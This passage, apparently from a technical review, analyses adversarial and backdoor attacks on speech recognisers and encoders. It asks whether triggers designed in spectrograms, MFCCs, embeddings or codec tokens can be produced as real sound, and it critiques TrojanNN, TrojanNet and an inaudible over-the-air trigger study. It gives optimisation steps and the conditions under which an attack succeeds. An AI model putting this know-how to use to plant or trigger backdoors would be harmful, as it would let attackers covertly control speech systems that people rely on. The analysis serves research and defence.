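They also attacked Sphinx, using full knowledge of how it works. This time they found the waveform by gradient descent, a search that repeatedly adjusts the samples in whatever direction reduces an error. The error was a reconstruction loss, meaning the distance between the features they had and the features they wanted:

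loss(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ · (MFCC(x)ᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here y is the target and z weights the coefficients by importance. The search handled one frame of 410 samples at a time. The preceding frame had already fixed the first 250, so the search had 160 free samples to match 13 coefficients. It still sometimes failed to match them.

Matching MFCCs this way worked no better than the simpler method. In an improved version, the researchers aimed for the right sequence of speech sounds instead of particular MFCCs. Sphinx represents each piece of a speech sound by average values of all 39 numbers, and these averages may not satisfy the delta equations. The program therefore used least squares to find static coefficients whose deltas came closest to the averages.

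The new commands worked as files but failed through a loudspeaker. Some contained spikes too sharp for the speaker's membrane to follow, and penalising these spikes didn't solve the problem. The important MFCCs of the recorded sound had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the file, but Sphinx still didn't recognise the command. An attack can therefore fail even when the features match closely.

Finally, Carlini and colleagues included playback through a loudspeaker in the search. They played the sound, recorded it, corrected the target by the difference and repeated this about 50 times. One command took 32 hours to make. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away, and only 1 of 377 human transcriptions had the right meaning. But the file was tuned to one loudspeaker in a nearly silent room, and nobody was speaking at the same time. The experiment shows that an attacker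 can play a complete sound with suitable MFCCs over the air, but it doesn't show that adding a sound to live speech would work.

### Carlini and Wagner: changing the waveform directly

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, dropped the separate inversion step. They treated the MFCC computation and the neural network behind it as one function, and calculated how each audio sample affected the final transcript. For a recording x and a chosen phrase t, they looked for a quiet change δ that minimises

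|δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

where ℓ measures how far the network is from transcribing t, and c balances this against loudness. The search adjusted the whole recording at once instead of frame by frame. It never has to ask whether some set of MFCCs belongs to a sound, because it only ever considers sounds.

They tested the method on DeepSpeech, a speech recognition network, using 100 recordings and ten wrong phrases for each. Every attempt produced exactly the intended transcript. The change was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which corresponds to a peak about one thirty-fifth as high. The attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe music as speech, with a change 20 decibels quieter than the original, and could produce up to 50 characters per second of audio, the most DeepSpeech can output.

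A little random noise broke these examples. Making them withstand it raised the distortion by about 10 decibels, and making them survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15. None of them worked over the air, which led Carlini and Wagner to describe the real-world threat as limited. In this report's terms, the attack is producible by editing. Each δ was made for one recording and one phrase, and Carlini and Wagner left open whether a single δ could work on any recording.

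Later work has loosened both limits. Other researchers soon made altered songs that still worked when played through a loudspeaker, by including a model of the equipment's noise in the search. Liao and colleagues' altered speech, described above, caused errors after passing through a room, though it didn't have to produce a chosen phrase. Methods for making changes that work on any input have also improved, as Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) note in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*. The targets have changed too, and many current attacks go through a neural encoder.

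### Learned embeddings: more numbers than samples

HuBERT takes 16,000 samples per second and produces 50 vectors per second, as *k2SSL* (2024) explains. In the base version each vector has 768 numbers:

50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers per second

*Improving Speech Inversion Through Self-Supervised Embeddings and Enhanced Tract Variables* (2023) uses the large version, which has 1,024 numbers per vector. That makes 51,200 numbers per second, all computed from the same 16,000 audio samples. As with spectrograms, randomly edited vectors therefore almost certainly match no sound.

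Many transformer layers end by rescaling each vector to a standard mean and spread, so doubling every number in a vector usually gives one that no sound produces. The layers also mix information across time, so each vector depends on the rest of the clip. An edit that changes only one vector is therefore unlikely to match any recording.

Even an embedding with more numbers may describe some aspects of the sound better than others. *ReVISE* (2022) reports that HuBERT's output, once sorted into discrete units, mostly encodes speech sounds and contains less information about the speaker and background noise. The continuous vectors of a similar encoder retain more. In *Neural Analysis and Synthesis* (2021), a network learned to rebuild mel spectrograms from wav2vec features alone, so the features must contain information about pitch and speaker.

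To find the sound closest to an edited embedding E*, a researcher can run gradient descent through the encoder g:

1. Start with a waveform y, either the original recording or noise.
2. Compute its embedding g(y) and the squared distance ‖g(y) − E*‖².
3. Calculate how each sample affects this distance, and shift all samples slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat, with the encoder's weights fixed.

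As with Griffin-Lim, a final distance that is small relative to the size of the edit is good evidence of a match, but a large distance is ambiguous.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* starts from white noise and searches for a sound that produces nearly the same network activations as a real sound. This is a useful control because the target activations came from a real sound, so a match certainly exists, as with an unedited spectrogram. If the search finds a very close match at one stage of the network, all later stages also match. A sound that closely reproduces a triggered embedding should therefore activate the backdoor.

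Zhang and colleagues show how far small changes to a waveform can move an embedding. They optimized the changes with 500 steps of gradient descent through HuBERT, Whisper's encoder, a speech tokenizer and an MFCC computation together. The similarity between HuBERT's original and altered vectors (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.881 at the input layer but only 0.079 at the final one. Whisper's final layer changed much less, with a similarity of 0.854. These changes only had to move the embedding away from its original value, in any direction. A feature-space trigger has to produce a particular embedding, which is harder.

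The effect of the changes also depended on their timing. A HuBERT-based recogniser had a word error rate of 192.84% on the altered speech (the rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors). When Zhang and colleagues shifted the same change in time relative to the speech, the rate was 13.92%, not far above the 9.83% for random noise of equal energy. An attacker in a room can't control the timing, so the attack suits audio files.

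An attacker who controls the encoder's training can choose the sound first and doesn't need to search for one. Yun and colleagues choose an ordinary noise as their trigger, and that noise produces the fixed vector in the embedding.

### Tokens that change on the way back

Some speech models take discrete tokens as input instead of continuous vectors. A neural codec computes a vector for each stretch of audio, replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook and stores that entry's number as the token. A decoder turns tokens back into sound. *Code Drift* (O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical codebook size as 1,024 to 4,096 entries.

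An attacker could write a trigger into the tokens by overwriting a few of them. The obvious test is to decode the edited sequence and encode the sound again. For an encoder E and decoder D, the tokens c survive if

E(D(c)) = c

Most codecs don't meet this condition. *LILAC* (Yi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 codec configurations on 50 recordings. After one round trip, between 11% and 85% of the tokens were unchanged, depending on the configuration. For Mimi, a codec used in speech dialogue models, the figure was 40%.

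This test can easily make a trigger look less producible than it is. The tokens came from real recordings, so every sequence had a matching sound, yet the codecs still changed many tokens. The decoder produces only one sound for each sequence, while many waveforms may share the same tokens. A sound with the edited tokens may therefore exist even if the round trip fails. A search through the encoder might find one, and it needs less precision than matching continuous vectors does, because every vector close enough to a codebook entry gives the same token.

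Good sound quality after one round of coding doesn't help to predict quality after many rounds. O'Reilly and colleagues repeatedly encoded and decoded speech with two versions of the codec DAC. On a quality scale with a maximum near 4.6, the 24 kHz version scored 4.30 after one round, compared with 3.97 for the 44.1 kHz version. After 25 rounds, the 24 kHz version scored 1.28 and the 44.1 kHz version scored 3.17.

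Yi and colleagues built a codec whose tokens always stay the same when they are decoded to audio and encoded again. The encoder applies a reversible transformation to the samples, rounds some of the resulting numbers to make the tokens and discards the rest. The decoder fills in invented values for the discarded numbers and reverses the transformation. Encoding the resulting audio discards the invented values and recovers the same tokens. The tokens matched for all 7,457 test recordings, and the proof covers every valid token sequence. Any edit of the tokens therefore has a matching waveform, though saving the waveform may clip it. Stable tokens make the codec more reliable for its users, but they also make token triggers easier to turn into audio files.

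Adding a sound to live speech is less predictable. *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* (2024) found that codecs can give the same audio different tokens, depending in part on the surrounding sound. A codec trained to avoid this still reached only 71.03% agreement across all its layers. Small timing shifts can also change the tokens. O'Reilly and colleagues shifted recordings by up to 2 milliseconds and found that the codecs whose tokens changed most tended to preserve audio best over 25 rounds. If this pattern holds more widely, codecs that suit attacks using audio files may be harder to attack through a loudspeaker.

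### What can be matched in each representation

The sizes below are for one second of audio. "Adding" means mixing one fixed sound with any speech.

| Representation | By editing the recording | By adding a sound | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectrogram, 98 × 257 | Exactly for a few edits, such as a volume change; approximately for broad patches | Roughly, for broad patches much louder than the speech; dark patches fail | There are more entries than samples, and mixing can't reliably remove energy |
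| Log mel energies, 98 × 40 | Most small edits, but not one isolated low band or one isolated loud frame | Roughly, for bands where the added sound is much louder | Bands and frames overlap, and the logarithm makes the change depend on the speech |
| MFCCs, 98 × 13 | Most small edits, within limits on loudness and sudden change | Not as a fixed change, unless the sound drowns the speech | Many sounds share the same MFCCs, but every coefficient depends on all bands |
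| MFCCs with deltas, 98 × 39 | The same edits, if the deltas are recomputed | As for MFCCs | The static coefficients determine the deltas |
| HuBERT-base embedding, 50 × 768 | Rarely exactly; a search may find a near match | Unlikely for an arbitrary edit | There are more numbers than samples, and the effect depends on the speech and its timing |
| Discrete tokens | Always with LILAC, apart from clipping; with other codecs, a search may be needed | Unreliable | Many sounds share a token, but tokens vary with timing and surrounding audio |

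## TrojanNN and TrojanNet: noise in the audio versus a pattern on the spectrogram image

TrojanNN (2018) and TrojanNet (2020) are early backdoor attacks on speech models that process spectrograms as images ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). TrojanNN adds a short noise to the audio, while TrojanNet pastes a small pattern of pixels onto the spectrogram image. *A Backdoor Approach with Inverted Labels Using Dirty Label-Flipping Attacks* (2024) draws the same contrast. Newer attacks exist, but defence papers such as *SpeechGuard* (2026) still cite both.

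TrojanNN and TrojanNet make a good comparison because their speech tasks were nearly the same. Both attacked networks that recognise spoken digits, using spectrogram images from the open-source project *Speech Recognition with the caffe deep learning framework*. In both, the attacker adds a backdoor to a trained network without seeing the original training data, then passes the network on to users.

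### TrojanNN: a noise at the start of the recording

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, compute the trigger from the network instead of choosing it freely. An arbitrary pattern affects many neurons slightly, so retraining the network to react to it tends to disturb its normal behaviour. The attack therefore looks for a pattern that strongly excites one particular neuron:

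1. The attacker chooses a region of the network's input and an internal neuron with strong connections to the layer before it.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the values in that region until the neuron responds strongly. These values are the trigger.
3. For each label, a similar search produces an input that the network assigns to that label with high confidence. These inputs replace the missing training data.
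4. The attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron. Each substitute input appears once with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label.

In face recognition, the attacker can paste the resulting pixels onto a photograph. For speech, Liu and colleagues warn that editing the spectrogram directly could change the content of the recording, so they converted the spectrograms to audio, added the trigger as noise and converted the audio back to spectrograms. They call this process lossy because it leaves random noise in the final spectrogram.

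The trigger apparently began as a picture. Liu and colleagues' code repository stores the speech triggers as image files computed from internal layers, and the paper doesn't explain how a picture became a noise. Their conference slides describe the trigger as an "sss" at the beginning of the recording. The trigger's origin matters little to whether it can be physically produced, because the triggered spectrograms in the test came from waveforms that contained an actual noise.

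The attack worked better with longer noises:

| Length of the noise, as a share of the recording | Accuracy on clean digits | Attack success rate, original dataset | Attack success rate, outside recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 92.0% | 82.8% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 15% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

The shortest noise lowered the network's accuracy by 7 points, from about 99% before the attack, so it was also the easiest to notice in ordinary use. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the 10% noise, without explaining the difference from 96.3%.

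The results on the original dataset are more informative than those on outside recordings. Liu and colleagues' face network classified people outside its training set with very low confidence. If the speech network behaves similarly, it will have low confidence in any digit when given an unfamiliar recording, so the trigger can change its output more easily.

The conversion to audio and back could also have helped the attack. If only the triggered spectrograms went through it, the network may have learned partly to recognise noise from the conversion. Liu and colleagues report no control in which recordings went through the same conversion without the "sss". But the conversion can't explain the whole effect, because the success rate rose with the length of the "sss".

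This was an over-the-line test. The test script in the repository takes a spectrogram image as input, and Liu and colleagues report no experiment with a loudspeaker and a microphone.

The trigger can clearly be produced by editing, and probably by addition too. Whether addition works depends on whether Liu and colleagues mixed the noise with the recording, as their description suggests, or replaced the start of the recording with it. Some later defence tests, such as those in *MDTD* (2023), include both kinds of trigger. The difference is small if the speaker hasn't begun to talk yet, but then software that drops stretches without speech might remove the trigger. Krčo and colleagues mention a 2024 attack on Whisper, triggered by environmental sounds, that this kind of filtering mitigates.

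Many later attacks also built their triggers as sound. Krčo and colleagues describe triggers that imitate birdsong or footsteps, and later attacks that use natural properties of speech, such as vocal timbre. TrojanNet instead treated the spectrogram like any other image.

### TrojanNet: a detector for sixteen pixels

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the original network unchanged and attach a tiny second network that detects the trigger. The trigger is a square of 4 × 4 pixels, each either 0 or 1. Tang and colleagues use only the patterns with exactly five zeros and eleven ones, which gives

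16! / (5! · 11!) = 4,368 codes

out of 65,536 possible patterns. Each code can stand for a different label, so an attacker needs only ten codes to control every answer of a digit recogniser.

The detector has four layers of eight neurons, plus an output for each code. It reads the sixteen pixels at one preset position and nothing else in the picture. When they form a code, the matching output should be close to 1, and otherwise all outputs should be close to 0. A final layer then combines the two networks:

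score = 0.7 · detector + 0.3 · original network

On a clean picture the detector contributes nothing, so the prediction comes from the original network. On a triggered picture, the original network can give another digit a score of at most 0.3, so the target digit is predicted if the detector's output for it is above 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

Tang and colleagues train the detector only on the codes for the first 300 of 1,000 rounds. They then mix in a growing share of other inputs, for which they train it to output all zeros. This prevents false alarms and hides the backdoor from tools that look for unusually strong reactions to small changes in the input.

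These other inputs affect how the detector treats a slightly damaged code. The main text lists both random patches of photographs and patterns of zeros and ones that are not codes, but according to the appendix, they all came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs. It is therefore unclear how many almost-correct codes the detector saw during training.

The attack success rate was 100% on all four image tasks (traffic signs, two face datasets and ImageNet objects). The table of success rates leaves out speech. For the spoken-digit recogniser, which takes 64 × 64 pixel images as input, the paper shows one example: the spectrum of a spoken "0", the same spectrum with a code on it, and a clean "9" for comparison.

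The only speech score is 99.95%, which measures how often the detector correctly gave no response to random patches from clean spectrogram images of spoken digits. Tang and colleagues counted a result as correct if every output stayed below 0.0001. This shows that ordinary speech would rarely set off the backdoor by accident.

The attack success rate for pasted codes would probably have been close to 100% for speech too, but it would have added little information. The detector recognises all 4,368 codes when it receives their exact pixel values, and its output then outweighs the original network's, whether that network classifies faces or digits. The experiment does not show whether any sound can produce a code in those sixteen pixels.

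### Can a sound produce the code?

The simplest case to test is an image in which each pixel is a single spectrogram entry. An audio tutorial for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, uses typical settings. Its frames are 255 samples long and start 128 samples apart, so neighbouring frames share almost half their samples. It passes on only the magnitudes as an image.

If the attacker pastes a code onto a silent part of this table and leaves everything around it silent, no real sound can produce the resulting table. The frame before the patch is silent, so the first half of the patch's first frame must be silent too. But that frame has energy at no more than four frequencies, so with its window applied it is a sum of at most four steady tones. Such a sum can't be silent for half a frame and audible in the other half, so the first column of the patch must be empty. The same argument then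 applies to the second, third and fourth columns in turn, so the whole patch must be empty, but every code has eleven bright pixels.

This condition is stricter than the attack requires, because the detector uses only its sixteen pixels. If the surrounding pixels may change, a suitable waveform always exists, apart from limits on loudness. Each frame of the patch contains 128 samples that are not in the previous frame. Those samples only have to give four frequencies the right magnitudes, and any phases will do. Once the phases are chosen, there are eight numbers to match, two for each frequency. An attacker with an audio file can calculate the samples frame by frame, taking into account the speech already in the file. Some energy spills into the surrounding pixels, but these affect only the original network.

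Leakage makes this calculation sensitive to the relative phase of the tones. Suppose a code has a dark pixel with one bright pixel directly above it and another directly below. Each bright pixel needs its own tone, and each tone leaks half its amplitude into the dark pixel. If the tones are in phase, the leaks add up and the dark pixel becomes as bright as the other two, but if they are exactly out of phase, the leaks cancel and it stays dark.

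Frame overlap causes a similar problem when the three pixels follow one another in time. A steady tone makes all three bright. To darken the middle one, the attacker can invert the tone's waveform from the centre of the middle frame onward, so that the frame's two halves cancel. The frames before and after stay bright because each contains the tone from only one side of this inversion. But the middle frame's energy shifts to other frequencies, raising the pixels directly above and below the dark one from 50% to 64% of the tone's amplitude. If the code requires those pixels to be dark too, the sound needs further corrections.

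The cancellation also depends on where the frames begin. The table below shows the values of the three pixels when every frame starts slightly later than the attacker planned, for audio sampled 16,000 times a second. A value of 1 is the full amplitude of the tone. The last column shows the middle pixel again, on a logarithmic scale that covers 80 decibels from black (0) to white (1).

| Delay of the frames | Pixel before | Middle pixel | Pixel after | Middle pixel, logarithmic scale |
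| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 millisecond | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 milliseconds | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 4 milliseconds | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When the audio is an uploaded file, the attacker may know exactly where each frame will begin, but a sound played in a room can arrive at any point in the 8 milliseconds between the start of one frame and the next.

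Tang and colleagues found a related weakness with face images, where the trigger worked only near its preset position. They trained an extra network to find patterns in other places and feed them to the detector. For sound, this might help when a code arrives several whole columns late, but it wouldn't help when the delay is a fraction of a column, because that changes the pixel values.

Live speech is also a problem, because a fixed sound can't reliably remove energy from it. If the speech where the patch is has a tenth of the trigger's amplitude, the bright pixels stay close to 1, but the dark pixels take the speech's value of 0.1.

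The attacker's best option is to place the patch where speech rarely has energy, such as the highest frequencies at the end of the recording. The five dark pixels are then already dark, and the added sound has to supply only the eleven bright ones. One fixed sound could produce the code there for many recordings, but only if it is timed correctly relative to the frames.

### What resizing and scaling leave uncertain

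The pixels in a 64 × 64 picture may not correspond to single spectrogram entries, because programs that treat spectrograms as images often resize them. For example, Macaulay Library's *From Sound to Images Part 1* (2021), about preparing wildlife recordings for image classifiers, compares several frame lengths and steps, then rescales all the results to fixed dimensions. A three-second clip at its sampling rate gives between 513 and 1,030 columns, depending on the settings. Shrinking that to 64 columns would merge 8 to 16 frames into each pixel.

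Shrinking the spectrogram image makes the code easier to produce. Each pixel then corresponds to a block of many spectrogram entries, so leakage and overlap blur mainly the block's edges, and a timing error of a few milliseconds matters less. The number of pixels isn't an obstacle either, because a 64 × 64 picture has 4,096 pixels, fewer than the 16,000 samples in one second of speech.

Enlarging a small spectrogram has the opposite effect. If the original has 33 frequencies and the software fills in the rows between them by averaging, a pixel in a filled-in row can't be brighter than both the pixel above it and the pixel below it. A code that needs a brighter pixel there can't be produced, even with an edited file.

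The conversion from loudness to brightness matters just as much. In the earlier example, speech at a tenth of the trigger's amplitude gave dark pixels a value of 0.1. On an 80-decibel logarithmic scale, the same speech is only 20 decibels below the trigger, so the value becomes 0.75. Some programs draw loud sounds in black on a white background, so a code would need eleven quiet pixels and five loud ones. If the software scales each picture to its loudest point, every pixel with the value 1 must be as loud as the loudest moment of the recording. Clipping very loud and very quiet values to pure white and black would help the attacker, because it corrects small errors.

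Neither Tang and colleagues' paper nor the instructions of the digit project specify the frame length, the frequency range or the brightness scale, so we can't tell from the code's geometry how hard it would be to produce as sound. For edited files, running the detector on a spectrogram image recomputed from the audio would have answered the question.

### Why small errors matter to the detector

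A sound only has to produce the code closely enough for the detector to fire, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure how close that is. The way they trained the detector gives little reason to expect it to tolerate much error. Every code has five zeros and eleven ones, so changing one pixel never produces another code, but swapping a zero with a one always does, and there are 5 × 11 = 55 ways to do this. Since the detector identifies every code correctly, its outputs have to change sharply when a swap changes just two pixels.

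The training also includes no blurred codes that the detector should accept. In the timing example, a 2-millisecond delay turns a 0 into 0.48, almost halfway between the two values that distinguish codes. The backdoor might still fire, because the detector's output only has to exceed about 0.43, but nothing in the training makes this likely.

An attacker could make the attack more likely to work by choosing codes whose dark pixels are grouped along one edge, or by training the detector on codes that have been played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. A more tolerant detector might react to ordinary speech more often, so the 99.95% score for not reacting would no longer apply.

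The TrojanNet pattern can fall into the lowest grade when pasted as Tang and colleagues do, because no waveform has the spectrogram that results from pasting it into a quiet region. Editing the audio could probably produce a sound that matches only the pattern's sixteen pixels, unless the resizing rules it out. Producing the pattern by adding a sound to the audio would require a quiet corner of the spectrogram and precise timing. TrojanNN's noise can exist as a sound without these conditions, so it is the more credible physical trigger, although Liu and colleagues never tested it over the air.

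## An inaudible trigger designed in a spectrogram and played through a loudspeaker

*Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger designed, like TrojanNet's, as a pattern in a spectrogram. TrojanNet's pattern stayed in the spectrogram image, but Zhang, Phan and colleagues converted theirs to sound before mixing it with speech. They then played it through a loudspeaker while people were talking.

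Zhang and colleagues use a waveform trigger, although the title suggests a feature-space trigger. An attacker chooses separately where to design a trigger and where to insert it. The design space is the representation in which the attacker picks the pattern, but only the insertion point determines what the attack success rate measures. In the paper's equations, the network receives F(x + τ), where τ is the trigger, so the trigger is inserted into the audio.

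### A trigger made of stripes

A two-dimensional Fourier transform breaks a picture into sets of parallel stripes, much as the ordinary transform breaks a sound into tones. For a spectrogram with H frames and W frequencies, each pair (j, k) stands for stripes that repeat j times along the time axis and k times along the frequency axis. The transform gives the strength of these stripes and their phase, which determines where the crests lie. Researchers call fine stripes "high frequencies", regardless of the pitch of the sound.

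Zhang and colleagues first checked whether networks use such fine detail. They trained a network on spectrograms of ten words, then kept only the finest 0.5% of the stripes in the test spectrograms. The network still recognised 46.1% of the words, compared with 88.9% for complete spectrograms and about 10% for guessing. The peak of the remaining sound was less than a tenth as high as the original's.

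Zhang and colleagues chose the trigger's stripes by adding one set at a time to clean spectrograms and measuring how much the scores of an ordinary network changed. They kept the roughly 5% of sets with the largest effect. An attacker can do this without access to the victim's network. When they chose the stripes using one network and attacked another, the attack success rate was still at least 93.09% for word recognition and 82.19% for speaker recognition.

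Three steps turn the chosen stripes into a sound:

1. Give every set of stripes a phase of zero.
2. Undo the two-dimensional transform, which gives a table the size of a spectrogram.
3. Undo the ordinary Fourier transform of each frame, which gives the waveform τ.

### What inversion and mixing do to the stripes

With all phases at zero, the table from the second step is, apart from a constant factor,

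s(t, f) = Σ A(j, k) · cos(2π(jt/H + kf/W))

where A(j, k) is the strength of each set. At t = 0 and f = 0 every cosine equals 1, so all the crests meet in one corner of the table. If the chosen sets are equally strong and make up 5% of a table of 124 × 129 entries, the corner value is about 28 times the table's root-mean-square value. That corner is frequency zero in the first frame, and a loudspeaker can't play frequency zero, so playback would remove the most prominent point of the design.

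Cosines are also negative half the time, while a spectrogram has no negative entries. The third step still works, because a minus sign can represent a phase of half a cycle. But when the victim's software computes a spectrogram from the sound, it discards the phase, including the minus sign, so every trough becomes another crest and a single set of ten stripes becomes twenty. Adding a large enough constant to the table would prevent this, but the method doesn't include that step. Overlapping frames then smooth the result, as they do for most edited spectrograms.

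Mixing the trigger with speech changes the pattern further, because the result depends on the phase difference θ between the two sounds. Where the trigger's number D is much smaller than the speech's number X,

|X + D| ≈ |X| + |D| cos θ

If D is a tenth the size of X, the entry can rise or fall by up to 10%, but on average it rises by only about 0.25%. The phase difference varies between entries and with the timing of the trigger, so loud speech scrambles the stripes. They survive best in pauses and at frequencies where speech is weak, although background noise interferes with them there.

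The convolutional network that Zhang and colleagues later attacked over the air adds another distortion. It comes from TensorFlow's audio tutorial, where it shrinks each spectrogram from 124 × 129 entries to 32 × 32. An image that small can't show more than 16 stripes in either direction, so finer stripes disappear or turn into coarser ones.

The network may therefore receive little of the intended picture, but this doesn't invalidate the attack. The network trains on mixtures of speech and τ, and it learns whatever trace τ leaves in them, even if that trace looks nothing like the design. The stripes are a way of finding promising sounds, and the attack success rate would be just as valid if τ had been generated at random.

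### Results with audio files

Zhang and colleagues use the term "data poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker only contributes poisoned clips. In training outsourcing, the attacker works for a service that the victim pays to train the model. This attacker can start with the stripes, then adjust the trigger and the network together while penalising changes that people are likely to hear.

In both attacks, the trigger starts at a random point in each training clip, so the network learns to recognise it at any offset. In a room, the attacker would play it in a loop.

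The file experiments covered six networks, three for recognising words and three for recognising speakers, with two datasets for each task. Poisoned clips made up 5% of the training data. The trigger levels below are in decibels relative to noise, so lower numbers mean quieter triggers.

| Attack | Input of the network | Trigger level | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Spectrogram | −14.6 to −30.1 dB | 99.52–99.93% |
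| Data poisoning | MFCCs | −10.6 to −17.5 dB | 98.22–99.92% |
| Training outsourcing | Spectrogram | −37.1 to −95.5 dB | 98.77–99.94% |
| Training outsourcing | MFCCs | −28.9 to −47.7 dB | 98.24–99.12% |

Accuracy on clean recordings fell by at most 1.72 percentage points.

For every dataset and both attacks, the network that takes MFCCs as input had the loudest trigger. This would be expected if MFCCs discard much of the fine detail the design relies on. But the networks also differ in architecture, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the features.

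The triggers were mixed into the audio and worked for almost every recording, so they can be produced by adding a signal to a recording, at least in a file. The reported trigger levels are harder to accept.

### What −95.5 decibels would mean

Zhang and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as

10 · log₁₀(trigger power / environmental noise power)

and average it over a short period, such as the first 0.2 seconds. The "signal" here is the trigger, whereas in most work on speech it is the voice. At 0 dB the trigger is as strong as the noise. At −95.5 dB, the level for a speaker recogniser attacked through training outsourcing, the noise has about 3.5 billion times the trigger's power, or 60,000 times its amplitude.

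In a room with 40 dB of background noise, close to the levels in the rooms that Zhang and colleagues used, such a trigger would have a sound level of

40 − 95.5 = −55.5 dB

Zero on this scale is roughly the quietest sound a person can hear. In a description of its audio laboratory, Microsoft puts a refrigerator at 40 dB, calm breathing at 10 dB and the noise from the random motion of air molecules at −23 dB. The trigger would have about a fortieth of the amplitude of that molecular noise. Zhang and colleagues did not play this trigger aloud, and a microphone could not have picked it up at that level.

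The number is also implausible for a file. The recordings in this test came from VCTK, a speech collection that, according to audEERING's *cstr vctk*, was recorded in a chamber with little echo and converted to 16 bits, so each sample is a whole number of steps. If the background noise in a recording has an amplitude of 30 steps, the trigger has

30 / 60,000 = 0.0005 steps

Adding a trigger this small to a whole number and rounding gives the original number back, so the saved file would be identical to the clean one. For the trigger to reach half a step, the noise would need an amplitude of about 30,000 steps, nearly the full range of the format. An attacker who runs the training can avoid the rounding by using software that keeps fractional values in memory, but this doesn't help once someone saves the audio as an ordinary file.

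Fractional values still wouldn't explain a 99.94% success rate if the noise is in the recordings. A detector that knows the trigger's exact waveform can combine evidence from every sample, so it can find sounds far below the noise. For noise spread evenly over all frequencies, the evidence is the number of samples multiplied by the power ratio. One second at 48,000 samples gives

48,000 / 3.5 billion ≈ 0.00001

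and the best possible detector needs about 22 to be right 99% of the time. Real noise is uneven, and a trigger could hide where the noise is weak, but this would have to make up for a factor of more than a million. The data-poisoning levels, by contrast, are low but physically possible.

One of Zhang and colleagues' own defence tests also indicates that the trigger was probably much stronger relative to the recordings than its listed level suggests. They reduced recordings to 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible values per sample, and the attack success rate fell only from 98.94% to 98.07%. They list the trigger for this network and dataset at −58.7 dB. Even if the noise filled the entire 8-bit range, a trigger that far below it would have an amplitude of about 0.15 steps, and most samples would round to the same values as without the trigger. With noise of a realistic loudness, almost no samples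 would change.

A likely explanation is that the noise power in the formula didn't come from the test recordings, or was on a different scale. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they measured the noise power. The high success rates may well be correct, but the extreme decibel figures are poor evidence of how quiet the triggers were.

### From replayed recordings to live speech

The over-the-air experiments used only the small convolutional network from the tutorial, which recognises words from Speech Commands. Even without a backdoor, it was the least accurate of the three word recognisers, classifying about 74% of clean clips correctly. Zhang and colleagues did not test speaker recognition over the air.

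In the replay test, they mixed the trigger into 200 recordings and played the mixtures through a loudspeaker at about the volume of conversation. They used two offices and an apartment, with the microphone 1 to 2 metres away. In the live test, three people read words aloud in one of the offices while the loudspeaker, 1 or 2 metres from them, played only the trigger.

The two tests represent different attackers. In the replay test, the attacker needs the speech in advance and controls its volume relative to the trigger. An attacker who can play any recording to a word recogniser could just play the desired word, so they gain little from the backdoor. The live test more closely matches the attacker Yun and colleagues describe, who can only add a sound to whatever the victim says.

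Zhang and colleagues ran each test with and without simulated room echo in training. To add the echo, they generated many room impulse responses from random room sizes and positions and applied them to the trigger before mixing it with the training clips. The echo only made the trigger more robust, whereas in Chen and colleagues' TrojanRoom attack, the echo is the trigger.

| Attack on the convolutional network | Audio files | Replay, no echo in training | Replay, echo in training | Live speech, no echo in training | Live speech, echo in training |
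| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | 99.67% | 41–49.5% | 80.5–90.5% | 35–41% | 65.5–72% |
| Training outsourcing | 99.33% | 63–75.5% | 84–93% | 40.5–44% | 73–76% |

The trigger almost always works in a file, but it failed in more than half of the loudspeaker replays when the poisoned training clips contained no echo. When the clips contained echo, the average success rate for data poisoning rose from about 45% to 87%. A network trained on suitable examples could therefore still respond to the trigger after it was played in a room.

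The attack also succeeded much less often with live speech than with replayed speech. In the office used for both tests, average success with echo in training fell from 88% to 68% for data poisoning and from 91% to 74% for training outsourcing. Replayed speech comes from the same loudspeaker as the trigger and shares its echoes, while live speech comes from a different place and its volume relative to the trigger changes as the person talks. The live speakers' voices were also new to the network. The experiment can't separate these causes, and three people are too few to show how much the success rate varies between speakers. Success did not differ consistently between distances of 1 and 2 metres.

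Zhang and colleagues also played white noise during the training-outsourcing attack. The attack's success rate with live speech fell to 66–69.5% at 45 dB of noise and to 63–67% at 55 dB. The 55 dB level is about 14 dB above the office's usual background, so the small drop looks like strong evidence that the trigger is robust.

This result may also be partly due to room noise or equipment hiss, since the networks learned to associate a faint, noise-like sound with the target label. The high accuracy on clean files doesn't rule this out, because those files weren't played and recorded in the room. Playing or speaking the same words with the trigger off would show how often the network still gives the target label. Zhang and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how much of the 65.5–76% for live speech is due to the trigger.

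Testing only replayed audio is still common. In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this attack as an example of a low-energy trigger. Their own trigger is a filter that delays some frequencies of a recorded voice more than others. They played 200 altered recordings to each of three speaker recognisers, and the backdoor fired for 78% to 99% of them, compared with 96% to 100% when the recognisers received the audio as files. They did not test live speech, and the results for τ suggest that a high replay score shouldn't be taken as an estimate of success on live speech.

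### Whether the trigger that works in a room is inaudible

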